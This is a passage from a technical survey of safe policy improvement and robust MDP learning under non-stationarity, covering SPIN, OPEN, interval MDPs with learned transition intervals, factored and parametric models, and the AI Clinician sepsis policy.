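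$$L=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R$$

per episode, and so by at most $mL$ over $m$ episodes. The second term is the change in reward, added up over a discounted lifetime of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The first covers the change in how often the policy visits each state, and it matches the lemma of Petrik and colleagues for two models a distance $\epsilon_P$ apart.

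With $\gamma=0.95$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\epsilon_P=0.01$ and $\epsilon_R=0$, the bound is $0.95\times0.01/0.0025=3.8$ per episode. Returns lie between −20 and 20, so after 11 episodes the bound no longer limits the total change. Keeping the bound below 0.1 per episode would require an $\epsilon_P$ of about 0.00026, which makes the environment practically stationary. The ageing fleet has exactly $\epsilon_P=0.01$, and its return at full speed changes by at most 1.25 per episode.

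Chandak and colleagues say the bound is tight, but their example of equality sets $\gamma=0$, which removes the transition term, so it tests only the reward term. Lobel and Parr's formula, rescaled to rewards between −1 and 1, gives 3.47 for the same numbers. The transition term is therefore slightly loose, but a tighter bound would not make the approach work, because the worst case is about as bad as the current bound implies.

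### Forecasting the return

Chandak and colleagues instead model the return directly, assuming that for every policy, the return in episode $i$ is $\phi(i)w$ plus independent noise with mean zero. Here $\phi(i)$ is a short list of functions of time, such as sines and cosines, and $w$ holds unknown coefficients. If $\phi$ is a constant, the trend is a horizontal line, which is the assumption behind the stationary tests.

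Their algorithm, SPIN (safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a few episodes and record the probability of each action taken. Divide the records between a training set and a test set.
2. For each recorded episode, use importance sampling to estimate what another policy would have earned in that same episode. Each reward gets a weight that depends only on the actions up to that point, which reduces the noise.
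3. Fit the trend to these estimates by least squares and extend it to the coming episodes.
4. Compute an interval for the forecast with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method from econometrics.
5. Search the training set for the policy with the highest lower bound. Then, on the test set, compute a lower bound for this candidate and an upper bound for the baseline policy, each with failure probability $\delta/2$. Use the candidate if its lower bound is the higher of the two, and the baseline otherwise.

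For the ageing fleet, a straight line fitted to the six returns gives a forecast of 10.86 for the seventh episode. This is slightly too low but correctly below 12, so full speed fails the test.

The wild bootstrap measures how far each estimate lies from the fitted curve and flips the sign of that error at random to create an artificial series. If the curve is at 14 in some episode and the estimate is 17, the artificial series has either 17 or 11 there, with equal probability. The algorithm refits the trend to each artificial series and sets the interval from the spread of the resulting forecasts, each measured against its own standard error. The safety test uses 500 such series. Drawing episodes with replacement would not suit this problem, because time is a fixed sequence, not a random sample. Different policies collected the episodes, so some are noisier than others, and shuffling the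 errors between episodes would ignore that difference.

Random sign flips make the artificial noise symmetric, but importance-weighted returns are skewed. This skew tends to make a lower bound conservative but an upper bound too low, and SPIN uses an upper bound for the baseline policy. The risk is probably small while the baseline collects the data, because its importance weights are then all 1, and larger after several policy changes.

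If episodes are equally noisy, a straight-line forecast for the next episode also has about four times the variance of a plain average, so it needs roughly four times as many episodes for an interval of the same width. Because SPIN bounds the two policies separately, it can reject a candidate that is always slightly better than the baseline when both have the same good and bad periods. Forecasting the difference between them would probably give a narrower interval.

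### Seasonal tastes and changing insulin sensitivity

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulations. In the first, a system recommends products to a user, and the reward for each product follows a seasonal cycle. The baseline policy chooses each product with probability proportional to its initial reward, as an expert might when first setting up the system.

The second simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin of its own. It uses an open-source version of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each episode is one day of 1,440 minutes, and the dose before a meal is

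$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{current glucose}-\text{target glucose}}{CF}+\frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}.$$

The policy consists of two numbers. $CF$ is roughly how far one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose, and $CR$ is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit covers. With glucose at 200 mg/dL, a target of 120, a meal of 60 grams, $CF=40$ and $CR=10$, the dose is $2+6=8$ units. The simulation makes the body's parameters oscillate between two known configurations. If the patient becomes 25 percent more sensitive to insulin, the right numbers are 50 and 12.5 and the right dose is 6.4 units. The old numbers would still give 8 units, and the extra 1.6 units would bring glucose down to a dangerously low level of about 40 instead of 120.

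The baseline policy is close to the best one for the patient's initial condition, and the safety guarantee is relative to that baseline. If the patient's condition changes and the baseline's doses become dangerous, a new policy that is nearly as dangerous still counts as safe.

Both simulations ran at four speeds of change, numbered 0 (none) to 3, with a 95 percent safety level. For comparison, Chandak and colleagues also ran the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues, which tests the average over past episodes. For each method and speed, they tried 1,000 combinations of settings such as the number of episodes between updates and the number of trend functions. They averaged the results over all combinations instead of reporting the best, because a user can't know the best settings in advance. The recommender had 10 runs per combination, and the diabetes simulation, which took longer to run,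 had one.

### Violations and gains

For the recommender, the violation rate is the percentage of the time that the policy in use was worse than the baseline would have been. The gain is the normalised improvement over the baseline:

| Speed of change | Violations, stationary test | Violations, SPIN | Violations, no test | Gain, stationary test | Gain, SPIN | Gain, no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
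| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9.4% | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The stationary test was entirely safe when the environment didn't change, and it gained more than SPIN because it didn't have to estimate a trend. At every other speed it exceeded the permitted 5 percent, at worst by a factor of four, and gained less than half as much as SPIN. The version without a test still forecasts the trend when it chooses a policy, so forecasting alone prevents few bad choices. SPIN's test barely reduced its gains, and at speeds 1 and 2 it increased them, because most of what it blocked was harmful.

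SPIN's failure rate was slightly above 5 percent at the two higher speeds. Each figure comes from 10,000 runs, so the excess is probably not due to chance. Changing the split between training and test data changed the rates only a little, to between 3.6 and 7.0 percent. But these rates are averages over many settings, so some combinations of settings could fail far more often than 7 percent. The rates also include episodes in which the baseline was running. If a new policy was in use a third of the time, a rate of 6.6 percent would mean it was worse than the baseline in about a fifth of its episodes.

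Chandak and colleagues published the failure rates for the diabetes experiment only as a bar chart, but they report the same pattern as for the recommender. The stationary test was safe when the environment did not change and failed far more than 5 percent of the time when it changed slowly, while SPIN stayed near the 5 percent target. The gains, however, were similar for both methods. The stationary test sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but lost that advantage by deploying others that were worse than the prescription. This comparison is less exact than the one for the recommender, because nobody can compute a policy's true return in the diabetes simulator and Chandak and colleagues had to compare average observed returns.

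### Slow change and false confidence

The stationary test did the most harm at speed 1, the slowest change Chandak and colleagues tried. They explain that fast change makes the past estimates fluctuate more, which widens the intervals, so fewer candidates pass and the baseline stays in use. When change is slow, the intervals stay narrow, and policies pass the test based on an average that no longer applies.

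In an invented example, a new policy's advantage over the baseline follows a cosine wave with a peak of 1, the noise per episode has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the log covers 100 episodes starting at the peak. If a full cycle takes 360 episodes, the average advantage in the log is 0.56 and its 95 percent lower bound is 0.46, so the policy passes easily. Yet by the end of the log its advantage has already dropped to −0.17, and it will keep falling for another 80 episodes. If a cycle takes only 36 episodes, the log contains almost three cycles, and the good and bad periods cancel to an average of −0.06. The standard deviation of a single-episode estimate also rises from 0.62 to 0.86, and the policy fails.

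At high speed, the test approves fewer good policies and its gain falls, so the lower violation rate doesn't mean that it has become better at recognising good policies. Harm can't keep growing as change slows down, because there is no harm at speed 0. The worst speed must therefore lie between 0 and the high speeds, possibly below 1, but four speeds are too few to locate it. The violation rate also leaves out how much each bad policy lost and how long it stayed in use.

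*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that danger arises when the environment changes faster than the learner can adapt. But it studies a different setting, in which a simulated car merges into traffic whose density and aggressiveness keep switching. The car must keep driving whether or not it has adapted. The method forecasts the next change and replaces risky actions if that change is larger than those the learner recovered from in training. In ten runs per variant, this mainly reduced violations shortly after a switch. Fast change is safer for a test only if the policy the test falls back on is still acceptable. A car that has learned to drive in different traffic has no such policy, and neither does a patient whose old prescription has become dangerous.

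### How much the trend assumption carries

SPIN's guarantee assumes that its trend functions can represent the change over time. A sudden break, such as damage to a robot or an upgrade to its sensors, violates this assumption, and Chandak and colleagues exclude such cases. Smooth change can violate it too. A curve made of sines and cosines repeats itself, so if its longest wave is exactly as long as the log, the forecast for the next episode equals the fitted value for the first. For the ageing fleet, one sine and one cosine of that length forecast 15.3 for the seventh episode, and full speed would pass the test. The real decline is smooth, but these functions can't represent it, so the model is misspecified in how it handles time.

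The experiments include some of this error. Chandak and colleagues varied the number of trend functions, so in some runs the curve could not match the true trend. The diabetes returns follow no simple curve, because the oscillating parameters enter a nonlinear system. SPIN still stayed near 5 percent. But both environments oscillate, which suits a curve made of sines and cosines, so a steady decline or a single permanent change would be a harder test.

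Even with the right functions, the theorem gives the correct coverage only as the number of episodes goes to infinity, and it requires the recorded trajectories to be independent. In SPIN they aren't independent, because earlier trajectories determine which policy collects the later ones. The algorithm also reuses old test data in later tests, as Daedalus2 does. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces an error, but argue that it is negligible next to the error from assuming stationarity, and the recommender results support that. As with Daedalus, though, the risk adds up over repeated tests.

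The interval also covers the trend, not the return on a particular day. Suppose the trend is at 10 and the true return varies around it with a standard deviation of 2. With enough data the interval narrows around 10, but the return still falls below 9 on about 31 percent of days. This hardly matters for a recommender with many users, though it might matter for one patient on one day.

### Seasons, jumps and unseen patients

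In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) argue that forecasts based on regression on the episode number extrapolate badly. Their estimator instead gives weight only to records that share a chosen calendar feature, such as the month or the day of the week, with the period being predicted. To predict a policy's value next January, for example, it can weight only records from earlier Januaries. A separate regression model accounts for what the calendar feature doesn't explain. In a simulation with eight seasons, their estimator predicted the second year well from a log of the first, while the older trend method, on which SPIN builds, sometimes failed badly.

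They also used real logs from the video app Kuaishou, learning from one month and testing on the next. The calendar method reached an average value of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for the trend method and 1.48 for a plain regression that ignores time. With ten runs and standard deviations of around 0.6 for the calendar and trend methods, the difference between those two could be chance. The approach works only if the future resembles the past, so it suits a seasonal shop but not an ageing fleet. It estimates values and learns policies but doesn't include a test against a baseline.

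For sudden jumps, *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) provides confidence intervals, on the assumption that the user knows when each jump occurred. (Other methods try to detect a switch and rebuild the set of transition models.)

Several papers from 2026 offer safety guarantees for repeated updates, but each still needs a condition to hold elsewhere. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, address the risk that builds up over many updates. They plan in advance when to deploy newly trained policies, using earlier learning runs to estimate the chance that each replacement is worse than its predecessor, and they limit the expected number of bad replacements. Waiting helps in their model because more data makes the next candidate better on average, which follows naturally from their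 assumption that all the data come from one unchanging population. In the ageing fleet, waiting would fill the log with records from when the machines were younger.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses conformal prediction with weights meant to make past cases comparable with new ones. The guarantee holds if the weights are correct, which requires detecting any change immediately. If they are wrong, the paper bounds the loss of coverage. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to write inventory policies and certifies a replacement for every future distribution in an assumed set. This guarantee also depends on the set containing the truth, but the set consists of distributions of future conditions instead of transition models.

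Newer diabetes experiments measure different things. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies a simulated patient's meals and reports average returns over six random seeds. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe-learning algorithms on some simulated patients and found that policies that met the safety limits in training often broke them on unseen patients. A filter that predicts each patient's glucose and discourages risky doses raised the time spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14 percent for two of the stronger algorithms. The filter relies on a learned glucose model, so it helps only as far as that model is accurate for the new patient.

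### When the policy causes the change

SPIN assumes that the environment would change in the same way under any policy. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, drop this assumption and explain why with a toy example of a robot. Each day the robot does its task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers all later rewards by a small percentage.

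Suppose that percentage is 1. On any given day, running earns 25 percent more than walking, however worn the motors are. But after 23 days of running, the daily reward drops below 8, and over 100 days a robot that always runs earns about 634, compared with 800 for one that always walks. SPIN compares the two policies in the same future episode, so it would correctly approve running every time, and its violation rate would be zero while the robot wore out. A better interval would not help, because the safety condition itself is inadequate here.

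Their method, OPEN, predicts how a policy will perform if it stays in use. It assumes that performance changes by a fixed rule, so that a policy's performance in the next episode depends only on its performance in this one and on which policy ran. (Another version can use several past episodes.) As in SPIN, importance sampling first estimates how the policy would have performed in each past episode. A second set of importance weights then corrects for the fact that a different policy caused the wear. Without this correction, a log from a robot that mostly ran would make walking appear to damage the motors.

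The last step regresses each episode's performance on the previous episode's. The inputs to this regression are noisy estimates, which biases the fitted slope towards zero, and more data doesn't remove the bias. If the noise is as large as the signal (in mean square), a true slope of 0.99 is estimated as about 0.495, so a decline of 1 percent a day looks like a loss of half the robot's performance every day. OPEN replaces each noisy input with a prediction from the estimate one episode earlier. That earlier estimate is related to the current performance but uncorrelated with the current noise, so for linear relationships the slope converges to the right value.

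Chandak and colleagues compared OPEN with the older trend method and with weighted importance sampling, which ignores change, in 30 trials per setting. The tests covered the toy robot, a mountain car whose engine weakens with hard driving, the simulated diabetes patient and an air ambulance dispatcher. OPEN generally had the smallest bias when the environment changed. It did better than the trend method even for diabetes, where the policy doesn't cause the change. When the environment changed quickly, OPEN's estimates were sometimes very noisy, as expected from a method that multiplies the weights of two whole episodes.

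OPEN gives a single estimate with no confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it unchanged in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". They describe a hard choice between OPEN, which allows for change, and older methods whose intervals assume a stationary environment. SPIN is a third option only when the policy doesn't cause the change. OPEN's assumption also fails for a motor that wears without visible effect until it breaks, because past performance then contains no warning.

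Performative reinforcement learning, a related line of research, treats the transition probabilities and rewards as functions of the policy in use. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the environment adjust slowly to each new policy and study when repeated retraining converges. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods of this kind reach only stable policies, which are the best for the environment they produce but can be worse than the best policy overall. Always running is a stable policy, because a robot with worn motors still gets more reward by running than by walking.

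## Learned transition intervals after the environment switches

SPIN and OPEN handle change by forecasting a policy's return. A planner can instead keep learning the transition probabilities and rebuild the uncertainty set as new data arrive. Robust policies already tolerate change within a fixed set, which is the case Grand-Clément analyses. After a switch, however, the new probabilities may lie outside any set justified by the old data.

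### Intervals from counts

An interval MDP has a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each transition. Its uncertainty set contains every transition model that respects these limits and whose probabilities add up to 1 for each state and action. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to find the worst model in this set. Every next state starts at its lower limit, and the remaining probability goes to the least valuable states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose three next states are worth 0, 5 and 10, with intervals of 0.1–0.3, 0.2–0.5 and 0.4–0.6. The lower limits add up to 0.7. The state worth 0 gets 0.2 of the remaining 0.3 and the state worth 5 gets 0.1, so the worst-case expected value is $0.3\times0+0.3\times5+0.4\times10=5.5$.

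"Probably approximately correct" (PAC) intervals come from counts. If $k$ of $N$ visits to a state-action pair led to a certain next state, the estimate is $k/N$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the half-width

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

The true probability lies outside $k/N\pm h$ with probability at most $\gamma$. As with the L1 balls, each transition gets an equal share $\gamma$ of the total failure probability $\delta$.

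*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) prints a different rule, which divides the half-width itself by the number of transitions. For the paper's grid world with 1,450 transitions, 1,000 visits and $\delta=0.01$, the correct half-width is 0.079 and the printed rule gives 0.00004, so the interval would almost never contain the true probability. The PAC intervals in the paper's experiments were generally conservative, and intervals that narrow could hardly have been, so the error may be only in the text.

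*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) divides the failure probability, as the proof requires, and also uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which rely on the exact binomial distribution and are much tighter for rare events. If the two-speed machine runs for 50 steps without a breakdown, the 95 percent Hoeffding interval includes breakdown probabilities up to 0.19, and the Clopper–Pearson interval only up to 0.071. Both intervals still allow for a breakdown. The method of Suilen and colleagues, however, requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible, and its uncertainty set excludes all others.

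### A thousand samples, then a switch

Suppose a transition succeeds with probability 0.9 for the first 1,000 samples and 0.5 after that. After 100 more samples, there are about 950 successes in 1,100 attempts, and the 95 percent Hoeffding interval is 0.823–0.905. If the agent has to repeat the attempt until it succeeds, the planner calculates a worst case of 1.22 attempts on average, but the true average is now 2. As with any uncertainty set that misses the true model, the total loss depends on how often the policy uses the transition.

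More data corrects this very slowly. With $n$ samples from before the switch and $m$ from after it, the estimate is on average too high by $0.4n/(n+m)$, while the half-width is $1.358/\sqrt{n+m}$. The interval reaches 0.5 when

$$n+m\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{0.4\,n}{1.358}\Big)^2\approx 0.087\,n^2.$$

With $n=1{,}000$ old samples, that takes about 86,000 new ones. The delay grows roughly with the square of $n$, so 100 old samples would need about 770 new ones, and 10,000 would need 8.7 million.

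Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent samples, although Suilen and colleagues say that it assumes a fixed distribution. With a mixed log, it bounds the distance between the observed frequency and the average probability over the log. That average is 0.864 here, and the interval contains it. A planner who knows a limit $B$ on how far the probability can have moved since the oldest record can restore the guarantee by widening the interval by $B$ on each side, because the current probability is within $B$ of the average. With $B=0.4$ the interval becomes 0.423–1, which is valid but nearly useless.

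If the planner knows when the switch happened, discarding the old records works better. The 100 new samples alone give an interval of about 0.36–0.64. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is part of a line of work on when to restart learning. It measures change by a variation budget, the sum of the largest changes in rewards or transition probabilities from each episode to the next. Like $B$, this budget is a property of the environment, and the planner may not be able to estimate it from the log in time.

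### Intervals that give way to new data

Suilen and colleagues use linearly updating intervals, a method from Bayesian statistics that Walter and Augustin published in 2009. Each transition has an interval for its probability and two strengths, a lower and an upper one, which express how many samples the interval is worth. The update has four steps:

1. Collect a batch of $N$ visits to the state-action pair and count how many led to each next state.
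2. Compare the observed frequencies with the current limits. The data conflict with the lower limits if any frequency is below its lower limit, and with the upper limits if any frequency is above its upper limit. Otherwise they agree.
3. Replace each limit $\ell$ by $(n\ell+k)/(n+N)$, where $k$ is the count for that next state. Use the upper strength for $n$ if the data agree and the lower strength if they conflict, so that conflicting data count for more.
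4. Add $N$ to both strengths, but stop at a chosen cap.

Without the cap, the strengths would grow with the log and the old data would dominate, as they do in the Hoeffding interval.

The experiments start every uncertain transition at 0.0001–0.9999 with strengths of 5 and 10. In the example, the first 1,000 samples agree with this prior, so the new limits are $(10\times0.0001+900)/1{,}010=0.891$ and $(10\times0.9999+900)/1{,}010=0.901$. After the switch, the observed frequency of 0.5 conflicts with them. The table shows what happens if the new samples arrive in batches of 100 with exactly the expected counts, and the capped version limits both strengths to 100:

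| New samples | Pooled Hoeffding | Linear updating, no cap | Linear updating, cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.857–0.943 | 0.891–0.901 | 0.891–0.901 |
| 100 | 0.823–0.905 | 0.856–0.865 | 0.696–0.700 |
| 200 | 0.794–0.873 | 0.826–0.834 | 0.598–0.600 |
| 500 | 0.732–0.802 | 0.761–0.768 | 0.512–0.513 |

Most of the adaptability comes from the cap on the strengths. Using the lower strength in a conflict hardly matters once the strengths have reached 1,005 and 1,010. With the cap, each batch halves the estimate's distance to 0.5, so the planner soon has a nearly correct estimate.

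None of the linearly updated intervals after the switch contains 0.5, though. The capped interval narrows as fast as it approaches, and the promised number of attempts is 1.44 after 100 new samples and 1.67 after 200, still below the true 2. The bound is therefore false throughout the adjustment, but by less and less. (After a switch in the other direction, from 0.5 to 0.9, the same delay would only make the planner too cautious.)

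Suilen and colleagues say that conflicting data can widen an interval again. This can happen with three or more next states, because the data can conflict with the upper limits while agreeing with the lower ones. With two next states that start from the same prior, a frequency below one state's lower limit is always above the other's upper limit, so both limits move at the same rate and the interval narrows. With real data, the capped interval in the example would shrink almost to a point, which would keep fluctuating randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

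Even in an environment that never changes, the intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true probabilities. Their width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but the sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. If the true probability stays at 0.9 and the data arrive in one batch, the interval contains it in about 58 percent of datasets after 100 samples, 34 percent after 1,000 and 12 percent after 10,000. Suilen and colleagues guarantee that the intervals converge to the true probabilities in a fixed environment and that they always allow at least one valid distribution. A planner who chooses them over PAC intervals loses the guarantee that the set contains the true MDP with probability at least $1-\delta$, and therefore also loses the certified lower bound.

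### Six environments and a swap

Suilen and colleagues compared four ways of learning the probabilities. Two were linearly updating intervals and PAC intervals. The third used single estimates without intervals, and the fourth used the much wider intervals of UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran each experiment 100 times in six environments:

- a chain of 30 states, in which each step either advances the agent or sends it back to the start
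- two aircraft that have to pass each other without colliding
- a slippery 10-by-10 grid with traps
- a choice among 99 actions with success probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99
- two betting games with six rounds, one with a win probability of 0.8 and the other with 0.2

Linear updating was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment, though PAC intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, both methods chose wrong actions after about 5 trajectories and recovered within about 100. UCRL2 made a similar mistake after about 1,000 trajectories and needed more than 100,000 to recover, because its intervals narrow slowly. By its formula, after 10,000 total steps, a state-action pair on the chain needs about 6,600 visits before the half-width drops below 1.

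Suilen and colleagues also subtracted each policy's true performance from its robust value, so a positive difference means the robust value was too high. The single estimates often gave positive differences. The three interval methods were conservative "in general", with some exceptions. The paper plots these differences but reports no violation rates, so it is unclear how often the robust value exceeded the true performance.

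In the switching tests, Suilen and colleagues changed the probabilities after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories. On the chain, the swap reduced the previously best action's probability of advancing the agent from 0.95 to 0.05. The old policy then had almost no chance of the 29 successes in a row it needed to reach the end. In the other test, the favourable betting game became the unfavourable one. They left out PAC intervals because their guarantee loses its meaning when the distribution changes, and they capped the weight of old data for the remaining methods. Only linear updating found optimal policies both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with lower caps.

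Like Daedalus in a changing environment, the method needed the agent to keep trying actions other than its preferred one, especially on the chain. In the main test, the agent did so 20 percent of the time. That much exploration is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a real system where safety matters.

The switching experiments measure how well the new policies perform, but do not test whether their robust values were valid bounds. Every uncertain transition in both environments has two outcomes, and in this case the interval narrows without reaching the new probability. The results are good evidence that a robust planner can recover from a switch, but its worst-case value during the recovery is best read as an estimate.

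An agent may be able to prepare for switches. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, learn interval MDPs for a sample of environments and give a PAC guarantee for an unseen environment from the same population. A drone operator could treat each day's weather as an environment. The guarantee would cover a new day of familiar weather, but not a change in the climate or the drone.

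### Assuming structure to save samples

Recent samples are scarce after a switch, which gives a learner reason to get more out of the data it has. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) studies a series of deployments between which only a few transitions or rewards change. The learner selectively reuses old data without knowing which ones have changed. It aims for a small average loss rather than a certified bound.

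Other methods assume that some probabilities are related. In a factored MDP, the state consists of several components, each with its own transition probabilities. For example, ten computers in a ring, each either running or failed, have 1,024 joint states. If a computer's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours, there are eight situations per computer. Ignoring repairs, the planner therefore has to learn 80 distributions, and every step provides data on ten of them.

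In their work on factored models, Schnitzer and colleagues first gave an ordinary interval learner a million trajectories. They then counted how many trajectories their best factored method needed to match its guarantee, at a confidence level of 99.99 percent:

| Environment | Guarantee to match | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | reward of 3.9 | 70,000 |
| Aircraft | 50% chance of passing safely | 60,000 |
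| Frozen Lake, two agents | 73 steps to the goals | 16,000 |
| Computer network | reward of 35.3 | 13,000 |
| Two delivery drones | 7% chance of safe delivery | 1,300 |

The reductions range from a factor of 14 to about 770. The largest is for a guarantee too weak to rely on for flight, but it shows how little the ordinary method can certify after a million trajectories.

All of this depends on the components being independent given the current state. Suppose two computers each fail with probability 0.1, but a shared power supply causes most of the failures, so both fail together with probability 0.08. A factored planner can learn intervals of 0.09–0.11 that correctly contain each computer's failure probability. Multiplying the upper bounds then limits the probability of a joint failure to $0.11^2\approx 0.012$, and more data only moves this limit closer to 0.01. Counting joint failures would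 reveal the error, since 100 steps would contain about eight instead of one.

A parametric MDP expresses transition probabilities as formulas in shared parameters. In an example from Schnitzer and colleagues, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and the probability of success at each position is a known mixture of the channels' unknown reliabilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If the data put $\theta_1$ between 0.8 and 0.9 and $\theta_2$ between 0.6 and 0.7, the probability of success at a position that uses both channels equally must be between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. Their method combines all such constraints into a region of possible parameter values and uses it to tighten every interval.

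With 100,000 trajectories and 99.9 percent confidence, the range between the truly optimal policy's worst and best values over the uncertainty set narrowed from 14.4–65.3 to 25.8–28.7 for a betting game. For the rover's probability of completing its mission, the range narrowed from 0–0.797 to 0.488–0.515, so the guarantee became informative. The wider ranges already come from a method that pools the counts of transitions with identical formulas, so the full benefit of knowing the structure is probably larger.

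Pooling has a drawback even if the formulas are correct. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, added pooling to SPIBB, so that an action counts as well observed once all the state-action pairs with the same formulas together have enough visits. This cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a grid world and a game of rock-paper-scissors. But over 1,024 runs, the worst results in three of the five environments fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling than without it. With pooling, one unlucky estimate affects many state-action pairs. Raising the visit threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the allowed margin, but this is little reassurance because the margin in one environment was 2,895.

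The method of Schnitzer and colleagues can sometimes detect wrong formulas. Suppose the data give an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 for the success probability at the mixed position. No values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ fit all three intervals, so the parameter region is empty. If the formulas were correct, this would happen with probability at most $\delta$, so an empty region is strong evidence that they are wrong. The planner then goes back to the intervals it had before the combination step.

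However, those intervals are computed from pooled counts, and neither the check nor the fallback undoes the pooling. Suppose the planner assumes that two motors share one failure probability. The first fails 9 times in 900 uses and the second 10 times in 100. The pooled estimate is 0.019, with a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.012–0.030. If the true probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1, the interval contains neither. The region still isn't empty, because a single parameter can always match a single interval. The motors' separate intervals don't overlap, so computing them before pooling would have revealed the difference, but only if the log records which motor was in use.

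## Sepsis treatment: patient records that omit what doctors knew

Doctors act partly on things they notice at the bedside and never write down, such as a patient's colour or confusion. This makes hospital records harder to complete than those of a factory, which can start recording which motor is in use. Statisticians call a variable a hidden confounder if it influences both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the data. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) models this situation as an MDP whose state has a recorded and an unrecorded part. The old policy depends on both parts, but the new policy can use only the recorded one.

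One much-debated real case is the treatment of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Doctors support blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but nobody knows the best doses, and practice varies widely. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a policy learned from intensive-care records, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

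### From hospital records to a policy

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and covered 17,083 admissions. Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each stay into 4-hour steps and built an MDP from them:

- They grouped the steps into 750 clusters by similarity on 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. Each cluster is a state, and death and discharge are two more.
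- An action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 actions. The lowest level is no drug, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave.
- The only reward comes at the end, 100 if the patient survives and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.
- The transition probabilities are observed frequencies. Transitions seen fewer than five times were left out, to keep the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

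They then solved this MDP as if the estimated probabilities were exact. They used no uncertainty set, so all the statistical protection had to come from testing the policy afterwards.

Komorowski and colleagues tested each policy using weighted importance sampling on patients it had not learned from, and computed confidence bounds with a bootstrap. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times with different clusterings, each time learning from a random 80 percent of the patients and testing on the rest. They kept the policy with the highest 95 percent lower bound on its value. That bound was above the 95 percent upper bound on the value of the clinicians' policy. They described the AI policy's advantage as guaranteed within the accepted risk, although a bootstrap bound is only approximate.

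The chosen policy was then tested on a second database, Philips's eICU Research Institute database (eRI), with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The clinicians gave vasopressors 17 percent of the time. The AI policy would have given them 30 percent of the time, and would have given less fluid on average.

These values are easier to judge as death rates. If a fraction $m$ of patients die and a stay lasts $T$ steps, the value is roughly $100\,\gamma^T(1-2m)$. With 14 steps, about the average in MIMIC-III, the actual hospital mortality of 16.4 percent in eRI gives 58, close to the clinicians' 56.9. A value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 1 percent, or about 8 percent without discounting. According to the paper, new treatments had uniformly failed to reduce sepsis deaths for 10 to 15 years. An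 error in the estimate is a much more likely explanation for the high value, though better dosing of two existing treatments could conceivably have saved more than half of the patients who died.

### The best of 500

The selection is one possible source of error because it again raises the multiple-comparisons problem. If none of the 500 policies were better than the clinicians and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false pass, 25 would pass on average, and the highest bound would probably belong to one of them.

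The second database largely solves this problem, because only one policy was tested there. It doesn't help with an error that both databases share.

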